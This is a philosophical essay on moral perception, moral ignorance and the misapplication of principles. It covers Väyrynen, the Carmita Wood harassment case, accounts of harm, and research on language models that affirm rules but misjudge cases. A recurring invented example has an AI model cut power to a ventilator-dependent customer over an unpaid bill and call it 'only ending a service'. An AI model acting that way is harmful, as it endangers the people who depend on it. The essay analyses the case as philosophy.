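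The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out the standard objections to the idea that we can perceive wrongness. One is that we perceive things that cause our experiences, and it is unclear whether wrongness causes anything. Another is that wrong acts, unlike cats, have no characteristic look. Audi replies to the first objection that when we see a theft, the theft causes our experience, and we perceive its wrongness through the features that make it wrong.

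The most developed alternative comes from Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*. In a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman (not the Harman who wrote about Emily), you come round a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. Väyrynen accepts that you don't have to work out that this is wrong, and that the thought arrives together with the sight. But something similar happens to Marie, a trained physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, sees a trail of vapour and knows at once that a proton has gone by. We don't need to suppose that protons appear in her visual experience, because she has made the inference from vapour to proton so often that she no longer notices making it. In the same way, Väyrynen suggests, people who already believe that it is wrong to cause pointless suffering pass instantly from the burning cat to the thought that this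 is wrong, and their revulsion makes the thought feel like part of the scene.

Väyrynen tests this against the best argument for moral perception. Norma and Alex both see the burning cat. Norma is revolted, and the act strikes her at once as bad. Alex, who can't feel empathy, recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour and works out that the act is bad from norms he has learned. Their experiences differ, and defenders of moral perception can say that Norma sees the badness while Alex only infers it. Väyrynen thinks that Norma's feelings and the speed of her judgement explain the difference just as well. A trained physicist differs from an untrained one in much the same way. So do two wine experts, one of whom says he tastes the fineness of a wine while the other tastes its qualities and concludes that it is fine. Both can recognise a fine wine, and it would be odd to credit one of them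 with an extra sense.

Väyrynen's other main point is that moral reactions don't depend on the senses. A photograph of a child living on the street can strike us as showing something bad, and so can a description of an assault we never witnessed. It is simpler to suppose that we respond to all of these with one capacity than that witnesses use a perceptual capacity and readers use another. Theresa has learned about Julio's pain largely by being told, and the supplier's model has only a text file, so if moral perception requires eyes and ears, it has very little to do with either of them.

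Even Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law, M, fits Väyrynen's account better than it might seem. If two lines look unequal and we suspect an illusion, we look more closely or get out a ruler. But when we suspect that a moral impression has misled us, Väyrynen observes, we usually try to think of a relevant feature we have overlooked, or imagine the situation from another point of view. M does something similar when she "looks again" at her daughter-in-law, who may be dead, so her reconsidering doesn't depend on seeing her.

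Wright defends the literal view with an example in which Joan watches some boys kick an old, defenceless dog. Joan disapproves *because* she sees that they are being cruel, so her seeing it can't be the same thing as her disapproval. This is a good argument against philosophers who reduce moral perception to emotion, but a weaker one against Väyrynen, who can say that Joan disapproves because she has instantly concluded that the boys are being cruel. Sarah McGrath argues that perception explains ordinary moral knowledge better than its rivals do. Wodak (2019) replies in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition* that inference can explain it too, and that if inference can't, intuition might.

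### What an unmade inference shows

If Väyrynen is right, Blum's case for a third kind of failure looks weaker. Theresa fails to move from "Julio is in pain all day" to "so this offer won't do". People make that transition with the help of moral beliefs they already have, so the natural explanation is that Theresa lacks the moral belief, or has a false one about how much other people's pain should count. She would then be morally ignorant, and describing her failure as one of perception would not identify a further kind of failure.

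But a person can fail to draw an inference even when she has everything she needs to draw it. Marie can miss a proton at the end of a long shift without having forgotten her physics. Similarly, John may firmly believe that one should help people who are struggling, notice that the woman is struggling, and still go on thinking about his tax return. In Aristotle's terms, he has knowledge but isn't using it. Väyrynen's account is compatible with this sort of lapse, which is the sort Blum describes.

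Even if people can literally perceive that an act is wrong, failing to know that it is wrong may still be moral ignorance rather than a third kind of failure. Some defenders of moral perception hold an impure view, on which a moral experience can justify a belief only if the person already has some moral knowledge that doesn't come from experience. On that view, a person may see an act and not know that it is wrong because she lacks this prior knowledge. *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* defends the pure view, on which moral experience needs no such support, against an objection from David Faraci.

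So whether moral perception is real perception makes less difference than one would expect, because on either theory we have to ask whether the agent already had the moral belief that would have made the neglected feature matter.

### Asking "does this matter?"

We could find out by asking an agent who already knows the relevant fact whether it matters, without giving her any further facts or arguments. If she gives the right verdict straight away, she probably had the moral belief all along but hadn't applied it. If she says that the fact doesn't matter, or is puzzled by the question, she probably lacked the belief. Unlike the correction test for the doctors, this prompting test doesn't correct any of her beliefs.

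It separates versions C and D of the ventilator case, which Sliwa's definition of moral ignorance groups together. Suppose someone asks the model in version D whether the ventilator matters, and it says yes and leaves the supply on. Its moral beliefs were correct, but it failed to get from the note to the right decision. If someone asks the model in version C whether the customer's death matters, it already has an answer, and that answer is wrong.

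When we question people, we have to ask about the particular act. If someone asks Theresa whether Julio's pain matters, she will say yes, as she would have at any time in the past year. We should ask whether it matters to her decision about the stool. If she stops and says that he obviously needs different hours, she had failed to notice something. If she says that he is getting what the policy provides, we should suspect that she has a false belief about what employees are owed. What she does afterwards is better evidence than either answer.

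Asking whether something matters hints that it does, because people seldom ask otherwise. Someone eager to please would say yes even about an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the shopping bags. It helps to ask about several features at once, most of them irrelevant, and see which ones she picks out. Some tests of moral sensitivity in language models do something similar by placing the important detail among many others in a long story. A wrong answer can also mislead. If Julio's union representative asks, Theresa may defend an offer that she has privately begun to doubt.

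A harder problem is that the question may set her thinking and lead her to a moral belief she didn't have before. How much help she needs is some guide to whether she already had it. McDowell counts it as part of a person's outlook that she can "be brought to see" one fact as the important one, and allows that this may take a skilful description of the case or some discussion of what a concept is for. That is too generous a test of what she already believed. With enough skilful description, someone might have brought the Hittite lord to see what he was doing to his captives, and we wouldn't say that he had known all along that it was wrong. The bare question gives better evidence than a persuasive one, and a verdict that takes an hour of conversation is weak evidence that she had the belief at the start.

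The agent's other mistakes are also evidence of what went wrong. If Theresa lacks one moral belief, her mistakes should cluster around its subject. She will handle illness and disability badly but keep her promises, pay people fairly and tell the truth. If her problem is that she doesn't notice things, she should make mistakes under many different principles. Suppose John misses the woman's discomfort on Monday, interrupts the same colleague throughout a meeting on Tuesday, and on Wednesday forgets that he promised to collect a neighbour's child. Whenever someone points out what he has done, he sees immediately that it was wrong. Since he can also state the relevant moral beliefs, it is much more likely that he doesn't pay attention than that he has a separate gap in his moral beliefs for each mistake.

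McDowell's theory predicts this kind of spread. *Virtue and Reason* argues that the separate virtues are aspects of one sensitivity. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is someone's right, even if respecting it upsets people, and a person who noticed only feelings would then do the wrong thing. So nobody can be fully kind without also being able to recognise claims of fairness, and McDowell extends the argument to the other virtues.

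Blum's looser view is that moral perception involves several different capacities, and that the same person can be good at noticing one sort of thing, such as physical discomfort, and bad at noticing another, such as a racial slight. This seems truer to life, and it means that recurring errors are better evidence of a failure of perception when they span many principles than when they stay within one area. If an agent errs under many principles but gives the right verdict each time someone asks, the fault is almost certainly in what he notices. If his errors stay within one area, he may lack a belief or have a local blind spot, and only the prompting test can help to decide. M's blind spot, for example, presumably covered most people her son might have married, and jealousy set its limits. If an agent errs under many principles and also gives wrong verdicts when asked, we might doubt whether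 he holds the principles at all.

A failure to notice can still be blameworthy. Defenders of the quality-of-will view treat what someone notices as some evidence of what she cares about; parents, for example, hear their own baby through a wall. Theresa's inattention to Julio's leg may therefore count against her even if all her moral beliefs are true, though a single lapse at the end of an exhausting week would show very little. Volitionists, who trace all blame back to a knowing wrong, will ask whether she could have done anything about it. DesAutels points out that people can't always control what they perceive, but also sketches how they might bring their habits of perception closer to the moral commitments they consciously hold. Once someone has asked Theresa whether Julio's pain matters, and she has said that it does, she has learned that she tends to overlook it, so she will have had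 warning if she ignores his leg again in next month's schedule.

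## Sexual harassment before it had a name: is "harm" a moral or a factual term?

Theresa would have understood at once if her colleagues had told her that Julio's pain mattered to her decision. But in the early 1970s, an American woman whose boss kept propositioning her had no agreed word for what he was doing. Many employers, officials and judges thought it wrong to harm women and knew that bosses did this, but they did not consider it harm.

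### Carmita Wood and the courts

Carmita Wood worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. According to Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, she resigned because the stress of fending off his sexual advances had made her physically ill. *Time* adds that Cornell had refused her a transfer. She applied for unemployment benefit, but New York State turned her down. Susan Brownmiller, quoted by Willis in an article on coercive control, writes that Wood had been at a loss when the claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years.

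Wood took her case to the women's section of Cornell's Human Affairs Program. Its head, Lin Farley, had taught a course on women and work in which every woman had quit or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved at work. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, planned a meeting where women would describe such experiences. They needed a name for the subject to publicize the meeting, and chose "sexual harassment". On 4 May 1975, 275 women attended, and about twenty of them testified.

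*Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by Wood's supporters (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), says the state ruled that neither the harassment nor the painful physical effects of her anxiety gave her good cause to leave. Officials called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". On this account, the state did not turn her down for lack of information.

Federal judges reasoned similarly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by sex or race, and several women whose bosses had fired them for refusing sex sued under it. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on such cases, and all but one held that the statute did not apply. The defendants had spoken of "bad manners", and the judges, according to Baker, saw a personal and isolated problem unrelated to gender or employment.

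These judges accepted a rule against sex discrimination, had the women's accounts in front of them, and decided that the rule didn't cover what had happened. That is very nearly a misapplication in the strict sense, but the word "isolated" complicates it, because it is a false claim about how common such cases were. In 1976 a new group in Massachusetts, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, wrote to more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's organisations, and every one that replied had received calls about sexual coercion at work. A judge who learned this would have expected more such cases. But no survey could have corrected the view that the matter had nothing to do with employment, since the judges already knew that women had lost their jobs over it. In July 1977 a federal appeals court held that sexual harassment does violate Title VII, though Congress had not changed the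 relevant words in the meantime.

### A gap in the shared concepts

In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Miranda Fricker (2016) treats Wood as a victim of hermeneutical injustice. Every society has a pool of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. Some groups have less than a fair chance to add to it, which Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation. A member of such a group may then have an experience that she urgently needs to explain to an employer, a police officer or a jury, but find that no shared concept fits it. This is an injustice because her position in society, not bad luck, has left her unable to make the experience understood.

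Fricker distinguishes degrees of this. Her minimal case is Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who is being stalked by a religious fanatic. Joe understands what is happening and could explain it to nearly anybody except the police, whose form has no box for it. Wood is Fricker's maximal case. She found her treatment upsetting and demeaning, but could not properly understand it herself until she talked to other women.

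Wood may not have been this confused. In the press release, a month before the meeting, she lists pinching, rubbing, leering and "immoral proposals" and calls such conditions "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". She makes a clear moral judgement, backed by a comparison, without needing the new term. But she had by then been talking to Farley's group, so the quotation doesn't show what she could have told the claims investigator.

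Berenstain's larger objection, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, is that Fricker leaves out women of colour by dating the understanding of sexual harassment to a group at Cornell. Berenstain argues that women of colour had been theorising about it for as long as they had experienced it. Baker's history supports part of this. Three of the six women behind the early lawsuits were African American, two of those three first complained of race discrimination as well as sex discrimination, and they had the idea of borrowing from legal precedents on racial harassment. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where a marginalised group has its own concepts for what happens to it. If that describes the early 1970s, the gap was mainly in what judges, officials and employers had bothered to learn, which gives them a weaker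 excuse.

The professor presumably lacked the concept too. Hänel (2020), in *Who's to Blame*, discusses Laura Beeby's argument that Wood and her harasser therefore suffered the same epistemic disadvantage, and that he might even be a victim of hermeneutical injustice. Hänel replies that the powerful can misunderstand their own conduct without being marginalised, and calls this a hermeneutical misfire. Such a man is still responsible, because other people around him have better concepts and he has chosen not to look for them.

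Hänel restricts misfires to cases where nobody has refused, but Wood had spent her working days refusing. Lacking the concept may have kept the professor from recognising what kind of thing he was doing, but it can't have kept him from knowing that she wanted him to stop. The same is true of Harman's Harry in the version set before the term existed.

### Reproach without blame

Cheshire Calhoun's *Responsibility and reproach* (1989) is about wrongs that a society treats as normal, such as the college plans of the 1952 father in Rosen's example. It appeared while many people were still learning to see such wrongs. In what Calhoun calls a normal moral context, people share a moral language, agree on most rules and can see for themselves which acts are wrong. In an abnormal moral context, only a minority, such as feminists in the 1970s, has come to see that some accepted practice is wrong.

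The argument is that an ordinary participant has little chance to find out that the practice is wrong, because nearly everyone accepts it and hardly anyone criticises it. Nobody can fairly expect him to know better, so he isn't blameworthy. But if critics excuse him and say nothing, the new standard never becomes public, and people don't come to feel that it binds them. So it can be reasonable to reproach someone who is not to blame.

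Krawec (2014), in *Relating Responsibly*, summarises the result as a dilemma. Reproaching a man who knew better is justified but has little point, since he has nothing to learn. Reproaching a man who didn't know is unjustified, but it serves to spread moral knowledge, to move people to resist what they grew up with, and to treat the man as someone capable of deciding for himself. In Calhoun's view, moral progress will usually mean reproaching men who didn't know, despite the lack of justification.

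The first half of the dilemma seems too simple, because a man who knows he is harassing someone may still stop when she reproaches him in front of his colleagues. The second half raises a question of fairness, since most people would resent a public rebuke for something they could not have known was wrong. The resentment seems reasonable when the speaker condemns the person, and less so when she condemns what he did and tells him to stop. Krawec rejects this distinction between person and act, following Thomas Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to attitudes that damage other people's relations with him. A sexist joke shows women what the joker thinks of them, whether or not he could have known better.

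Calhoun's excuse also covers only some cases of misapplied principles. Norlock explains in *Moral Aims*, a review of Calhoun's essays, that people in a normal moral context may still disagree about how to apply their rules. Someone who applies a shared rule badly where everyone else applies it well can't use his society's blindness as an excuse. The judge who dismissed a harassment case in 1975 has a claim to Calhoun's excuse, but a judge who gave the same reasons in 1995 would not. The supplier's model in version C of the ventilator case has no claim to it either, because almost everyone already knows that stopping a person's ventilator seriously harms her.

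### Worse off than she would have been

Whether Wood's employer and the model in version C made moral or factual mistakes depends partly on what "harm" means. *Seriously harming people is wrong* is a moral principle, but "harm" itself may be a factual term, like "poison". According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, we need to find out what harm is to apply claims about it correctly in particular cases.

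The best-known answer, the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this in terms of possible worlds, so that an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. To judge whether the professor harmed Wood, we compare what happened with a world as similar as possible in which he leaves her alone. In that world she keeps her job and her health. Medical and employment evidence could establish nearly all of this.

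"Worse off" involves an evaluation, since it depends on what is good for a person. But the evaluation isn't a moral one, because people who disagree completely about whether a war is just can agree that it leaves the wounded worse off. On this account, then, a person who fails to see harm is factually ignorant. This gives an odd result for version C. The model already predicts that the customer will die if it disconnects her and live if it doesn't, so it would be missing only an obvious inference or the meaning of a word.

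The account has a well-known difficulty, which is also the model's excuse. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, when Batman has obviously only failed to benefit him. A supplier that says it is "only ending a service" is claiming that it, too, is only failing to benefit someone.

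Philosophers have tried several repairs. *Harming as making worse off* counts an event as a harm only if it makes the person as badly off as she is, rather than merely allowing it. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the comparative account with its main rival, which defines harm as being badly off rather than worse off. Alastair Norcross, whom Eggleston criticises in *Some Acts Really Harm*, holds that an act harms someone only in comparison with a particular alternative. Norcross's view explains how the model could go wrong while knowing everything. The customer is far worse off than if the supply had stayed on, but no worse off than if the supplier had never connected her, and the phrase "ending a service" invites the second comparison. Other philosophers, including Ben Bradley, think the concept of harm is unfit for its role in moral theories, and *Doing Away with Skepticism about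 Harm* (2025) responds to them.

### "Harms", "seriously" and "consented"

To apply the distinction between making and allowing, we have to decide which the supplier does. The physical facts don't obviously help. When doctors switch off a ventilator because the patient has refused further treatment, many writers on medical ethics say they let him die. If an enemy flips the same switch, he kills the patient. One explanation is that the doctors are entitled to stop the treatment and the enemy isn't. If so, we need to know who owes what to whom before we can tell who has harmed the patient. The supplier has taken this woman on as a customer, and may know that she relies on its electricity to stay alive. If it owes her continued supply, at least until she has an alternative, cutting her off harms her. The model's mistake would then be a moral one, about what the supplier owes her.

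Another explanation doesn't appeal to morality. The doctors withdraw help they are providing themselves, while the enemy interrupts someone else's. By that test the supplier also withdraws its own help, so the model is right that this harms nobody in the strict sense. But it would be absurd for the model to conclude that it may go ahead, because a ban on harming, read so narrowly, needs to be joined by a principle against letting people who depend on you die over an unpaid bill. The error is therefore moral on either explanation, but the model misapplies the principle it affirms only on the first.

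The word "seriously" calls for a different judgement. We can use the comparative account to work out how much worse off Wood was, but not how much worse off counts as serious. New York's officials seem to have known about her symptoms and still found her reasons "non-compelling". Another official with the same medical notes might have found her reasons compelling, and the two would disagree about what a woman should have to put up with to keep a job. The threshold also depends on the consequences of the judgement, since we require less harm to grant someone unemployment benefit than to send a man to prison. None of this helps the model in version C, because death is serious by any threshold.

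The last judgement concerns consent, which can make it permissible to leave someone worse off, as when a surgeon respects a patient's refusal of surgery. In the press release, Janet Oestreich, a 23-year-old bartender and waitress, describes customers' sexual abuse and threats, and employers who expect staff to tolerate it because the customer is always right. If she smiles and says nothing because she lives on tips, we can know how she responded and what she feared without knowing whether she consented. Nearly everybody does things at work that they wouldn't do unpaid, and an employer may make serving drinks a condition of the job. To say that he may not make tolerating abuse a condition, and that her silence therefore doesn't count as consent, we need a view about what employers may fairly demand. The model might similarly point out that the customer signed a contract permitting disconnection,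 but how much her signature permits is partly a moral question.

"Harm" is a factual term in clear cases and a moral one in borderline cases. Everyone who accepts the facts agrees that a broken leg is a harm. But people need moral opinions to decide whether someone inflicted a loss or only declined to prevent it, whether the loss was bad enough to count as harm, and whether the victim's agreement was real.

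### Whether the description comes apart from the judgement

Philosophers have argued about this mixture in their work on thick concepts such as cruelty, which Łukomska (2022), in *Moral Evil as a "Thick" Ethical Concept*, describes as both descriptive and normative. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn held that the two elements can be separated, so that "cruel" would mean something like "causes suffering for its own sake", plus disapproval. Bernard Williams and John McDowell denied that this is always possible. They argued that, apart from the point of disapproving of them, the acts may have nothing visible in common, and somebody who didn't see that point couldn't say which new acts belong with them.

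"Sexual harassment" is a good test because we know when people began to define it. Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment* quotes Farley's 1978 definition, which covers conduct by men that a woman has neither invited nor returned and that puts her sex role ahead of her job. A clerk with no moral views could check whether she had invited the conduct, but he would find it harder to tell whether it put her sex role first. A supervisor who praises a typist's legs every morning seems to do this, while one who praises her new coat once seems not to. To keep sorting such cases, the clerk would have to understand what it does to a woman to be treated at work chiefly as a sexual prospect.

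Crary (2018) argues that feminists need ethically non-neutral ways of looking at the world to see sexist patterns at all, and that Fricker and others in the analytic tradition have neglected this. If Crary is right, the judges of 1975 could not have described the cases properly while staying neutral, because a description without moral terms would have left something out.

But a person can understand a point of view without sharing it. A lawyer who privately thinks the whole subject overblown can learn to predict very accurately what a court will call harassment, much as an atheist can learn what counts as blasphemy. So an outsider can learn which acts belong to the class, though he does so by asking what the insiders object to. Separating the term's factual content from the moral judgment may therefore be possible in principle but of little use to someone who has to classify a new case by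 himself.

The factual and moral parts of "harm" are easier to separate than those of "harassment". A person can recognise, without disapproving of anything, that the customer in version C will lose her life. Any moral content in "harm" lies in the distinction between harming and ceasing to help, which the model gets wrong.

### Whether the agent knows the principle

An agent who is wrong about what counts as harm can still recite the principle that harming people is wrong, which raises the question of what he knows when he recites it. *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* makes the general point that a theory of blame for moral ignorance needs some account of moral knowledge. Three accounts suggest that the agent knows less than he seems to.

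The pupil in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* who writes 1004 after 1000 can say "add 2" as well as his teacher. Wittgenstein observes that someone can always find an interpretation on which an action agrees with a rule. He concludes that grasping a rule isn't a matter of interpreting it, and that people show their grasp of a rule in what they do from one case to the next. Now suppose that the model in version C has always used "harm" for any serious loss that one person causes another, except by ending a service. All of its verdicts might have been correct until the day of the disconnection. On this view, it never held the principle that people express with the same words. It held a narrower one, and it doesn't know that ending a service can harm someone.

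If following a rule depends on what a community agrees to count as following it, the professor's classification seems correct and Wood's wrong, because in 1970 most of the community would not have counted his behaviour as harm. Wood avoided this problem by comparing the pinching and leering to bad air and unsafe machines, which people already agreed were harmful to a workplace's staff. The African American plaintiffs made the same kind of comparison with racial harassment. Wood and the plaintiffs were showing people that a rule they already followed elsewhere, continued in the same way, covered this case too.

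Henry Richardson's 1990 article "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" turns this into a method. Richardson thinks general norms are usually too indefinite to apply to hard cases, and that we should make them more specific by adding clauses about who, what, when, how and to whom. The new norm must cover only cases that the old one covered, and the additions must be relevant to it. Once a norm is specific enough, we can see what it requires without further deliberation. "Seriously harming people is wrong" might become "Cutting off power that someone needs to breathe is wrong". With that norm, the model in version C, which already knows what the customer needs, would have nothing left to work out. On this account, its mistake is ignorance of the more specific principle, which is ordinary moral ignorance.

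The finer norm moves the classifying judgement but doesn't remove it. To accept that norm as a version of the old one, someone has to judge that cutting off such power counts as seriously harming people. Whoever writes the norm makes that judgement once, about a kind of act, so nobody has to make it again about a particular customer. This benefits the customer. But it also means that the model could be ignorant of the finer principle because it misclassifies, rather than misclassifying because it is ignorant of the principle.

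Alison Hills's "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) distinguishes knowing a moral truth from understanding why it is true. In one example, Eleanor enjoys meat until a reliable friend tells her that eating it is wrong. She believes the friend, and may well know that it is wrong, but she couldn't say why. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities: to follow an explanation, to give one in one's own words, to draw the moral conclusion from the reasons for it, and to do the same in similar cases. The model in version C has the reason, a probable death, but doesn't draw the conclusion. It could still know the principle from testimony, as Eleanor may. On Hills's account, its failure is a lack of understanding, which leaves open whether it is ignorant of any particular proposition.

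The obvious reply is that competent people slip, like the physician who misses measles in one patient out of a hundred. A kind man who once fails to see that he has hurt his sister still knows that hurting people is wrong. Hills allows for this, since the abilities have to show only in the right sort of circumstances. If every wrong verdict proved that the agent lacked some more specific principle, nobody would know any principle, because we could always write one specific enough to fit the verdict. "It is wrong to disconnect a customer with a six-hour battery when no crew is free for two days" is true, but saying that the model lacked this principle only restates its error. A missing principle explains an error when it is general enough to predict other mistakes.

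Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write the numbers in order. The pupil may get one wrong now and then, or he may swap every pair, writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. In the second case we are inclined to say that he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between occasional and systematic mistakes. They differ in frequency and pattern, so a single mistake rarely shows which kind it is.

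As with Theresa, the evidence is in the other cases, here the model's treatment of its other customers. If the model has protected forty people with dialysis machines and oxygen concentrators, and wrote its remark about "ending a service" only once, the disconnection looks like a slip by an agent that knows the principle. If it cut off the dialysis patients too, it doesn't know the general truth that ending a service can harm people. Unless the model produced the remark afterwards to fit a decision already made, the remark favours the second reading, because anyone who really accepts that reason should accept it for every customer. The district judges are easier to place. Five courts out of six gave the same verdict, on broadly similar reasoning, about different women in different cities, which is too consistent to be a run of slips.

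A defender of the asymmetry thesis will treat the two readings differently, even though the model switches off the same machine on both. If the model lacks the general truth, it is morally ignorant and has no excuse. If it slipped, it knew everything it needed to know about right and wrong, and whether it has an excuse depends on whether it was careless, as with Emily and her wall. The agent with the better moral knowledge therefore has the better chance of an excuse.

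## Language models that state a rule and then misjudge the case

The model that disconnects the ventilator is invented, but real language models also affirm sound moral principles and then give wrong verdicts on particular cases. Researchers have studied this in several ways. A wrong verdict doesn't by itself show that a model misapplied a principle, because the model may have got the facts wrong or never held the principle.

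### A surgeon and a blood transfusion

In July 2025 Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang published *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They altered well-known puzzles and medical dilemmas so that the usual answer no longer applied, then tested several commercially available models on them. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where Nadkarni and Klang work, describes two of the altered cases.

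One example is a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and at the hospital the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, a possibility many people don't consider. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother.

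Another case is a classic dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

The riddle asks who the surgeon is, so the models that got it wrong made no moral mistake. The transfusion case does ask what the doctors ought to do, and the reasoning behind the wrong answer would go like this:

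1. Doctors should override parents who refuse a treatment that their child needs to survive.
2. These parents have refused.
3. So the doctors should override them.

Many people would accept step 1, and step 3 follows. Step 2 is false, and someone with no moral opinions could show this by pointing to the line about consent. The model was not reasoning from a correct description of the case, so this is not a misapplied principle in the strict sense. It is closer to version D of the ventilator case, where the decisive line is in the text but does not affect the decision, although the model in version D asserted nothing false.

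The models may have misread the case as one in which the parents objected. They may have understood that the parents consented but classified the case wrongly. That mistake is hard to make sense of, since there was no refusal to override, though an over-cautious adviser might want a court order in case the parents changed their minds. Or the models may have recalled the usual answer to a famous dilemma that the text resembles, without working out what this text describes or how to classify it.

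Klang favours something like recall as the explanation, and says that AI "may default to the most familiar or intuitive answer". But misreading the case could produce the same wrong answers. Two further tests would help to tell these explanations apart. We could ask the model whether the parents have agreed to the transfusion. A model that misread the case would say no, while a model that recalled the answer would probably say yes once the question had directed it to the line about consent. We could also disguise the case, so that parents who distrust hospitals have agreed to dialysis. If the model was relying on recall, it should now get the answer right, since there is no famous text to copy. If it tends to misread statements about consent, it should do no better than before.

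If the model answers the original dilemma correctly from memory, its answer is no evidence that it applied a principle there either.

### Whether newer models still do this

The closest evidence about the models of 2026 comes from other altered puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, enough for four people to have one each. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered versions, and most of their mistakes on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that was no longer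 there. The 100 people who took the same test got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could had plainly memorised the riddle. Having memorised a riddle raised a model's odds of answering the original correctly by about 43% and lowered its odds on the altered version by about 24%. We should expect this if the wrong answers came from recall, and misreading wouldn't explain it.

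Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, ran a similar test with the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows doesn't hide the car, and the contestant does better by switching. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he would have shown the ordinary one only half the time. So staying wins two times out of three. Several models still answered that the contestant should switch.

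Models without a reasoning step did worst when Avena and colleagues disguised familiar problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave literal answers to most of the altered riddles. The habit of giving a remembered answer therefore varies a good deal between models and settings. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), frontier models gave answers to altered linguistics puzzles that nobody could have derived from the remaining clues. Recall is one possible cause, but the paper also lists guesses from better-known languages. These experiments show that models of early 2026 could still give a famous answer to a changed question. None of the items was a moral case, so the experiments don't show that a current model would override parents who had consented.

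### Abstract values and concrete verdicts

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), by Nunes and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that seems to bear more directly on principles. It used two instruments from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate in the abstract how much each kind of concern matters to right and wrong. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they rate how wrong particular acts are, such as laughing at a disabled stranger. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave valid results. Each was fairly consistent within each instrument, but its abstract answers conflicted with its verdicts on the vignettes, which the paper describes as hypocrisy.

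The conflict doesn't show that either model misapplied a principle. The questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to loyalty, and a person can give it great weight and still judge a particular betrayal leniently because he thinks it a small one. Among people, we can also ask whether those who care more about loyalty judge disloyalty more harshly. But a model that answers the same questions many times is more like one person on different days, and its answers may vary too little to show such a correlation, however faithfully it applies its values. "Hypocrisy" is also the wrong word for misapplication, because someone who misapplies a principle does hold it, whereas a hypocrite professes a principle that doesn't govern what he does.

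Later work has mostly cast doubt on whether the abstract answers express anything stable. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared questionnaire scores with judgements of concrete dilemmas in several languages, and found only scattered associations, which varied by language. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes that such scores don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It cites a finding that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity that the prompt suggests.

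*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) is more recent and provides better evidence of hypocrisy. In the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their estimates were close to what the rules of probability require. Yet they judged a hypothetical person who gave the same kind of estimate to be less competent and less moral, and did so more strongly than people do. In the original human study, participants often called such a person sexist.

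This comes closer to misapplication. The models presumably accept that sexism is wrong, and they know what the person estimated and on what grounds. If a sound estimate isn't sexist, they have misclassified it. But people disagree about whether voicing such an estimate is objectionable. The models also never called their own estimates innocent, and they may not have considered whether they were.

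*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports another error that resembles misapplying a known rule. When asked which of several procedures are explicitly prohibited, several models picked transplanting a monkey zygote into a human uterus but left out gestating a human embryo in a baboon. Each option described its procedure fully, and anyone who objects to the first procedure should object at least as much to the second. However, the question was about what the rules prohibit, so a model could have made this mistake because it didn't know the rules.

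### Following a rule in a hard case

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, the most extensive test of how models treat moral rules, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 scenarios, each with a strong reason to break a rule such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Each model answered every scenario 60 times, with the question in three forms and the options in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often it chose to break the rule.

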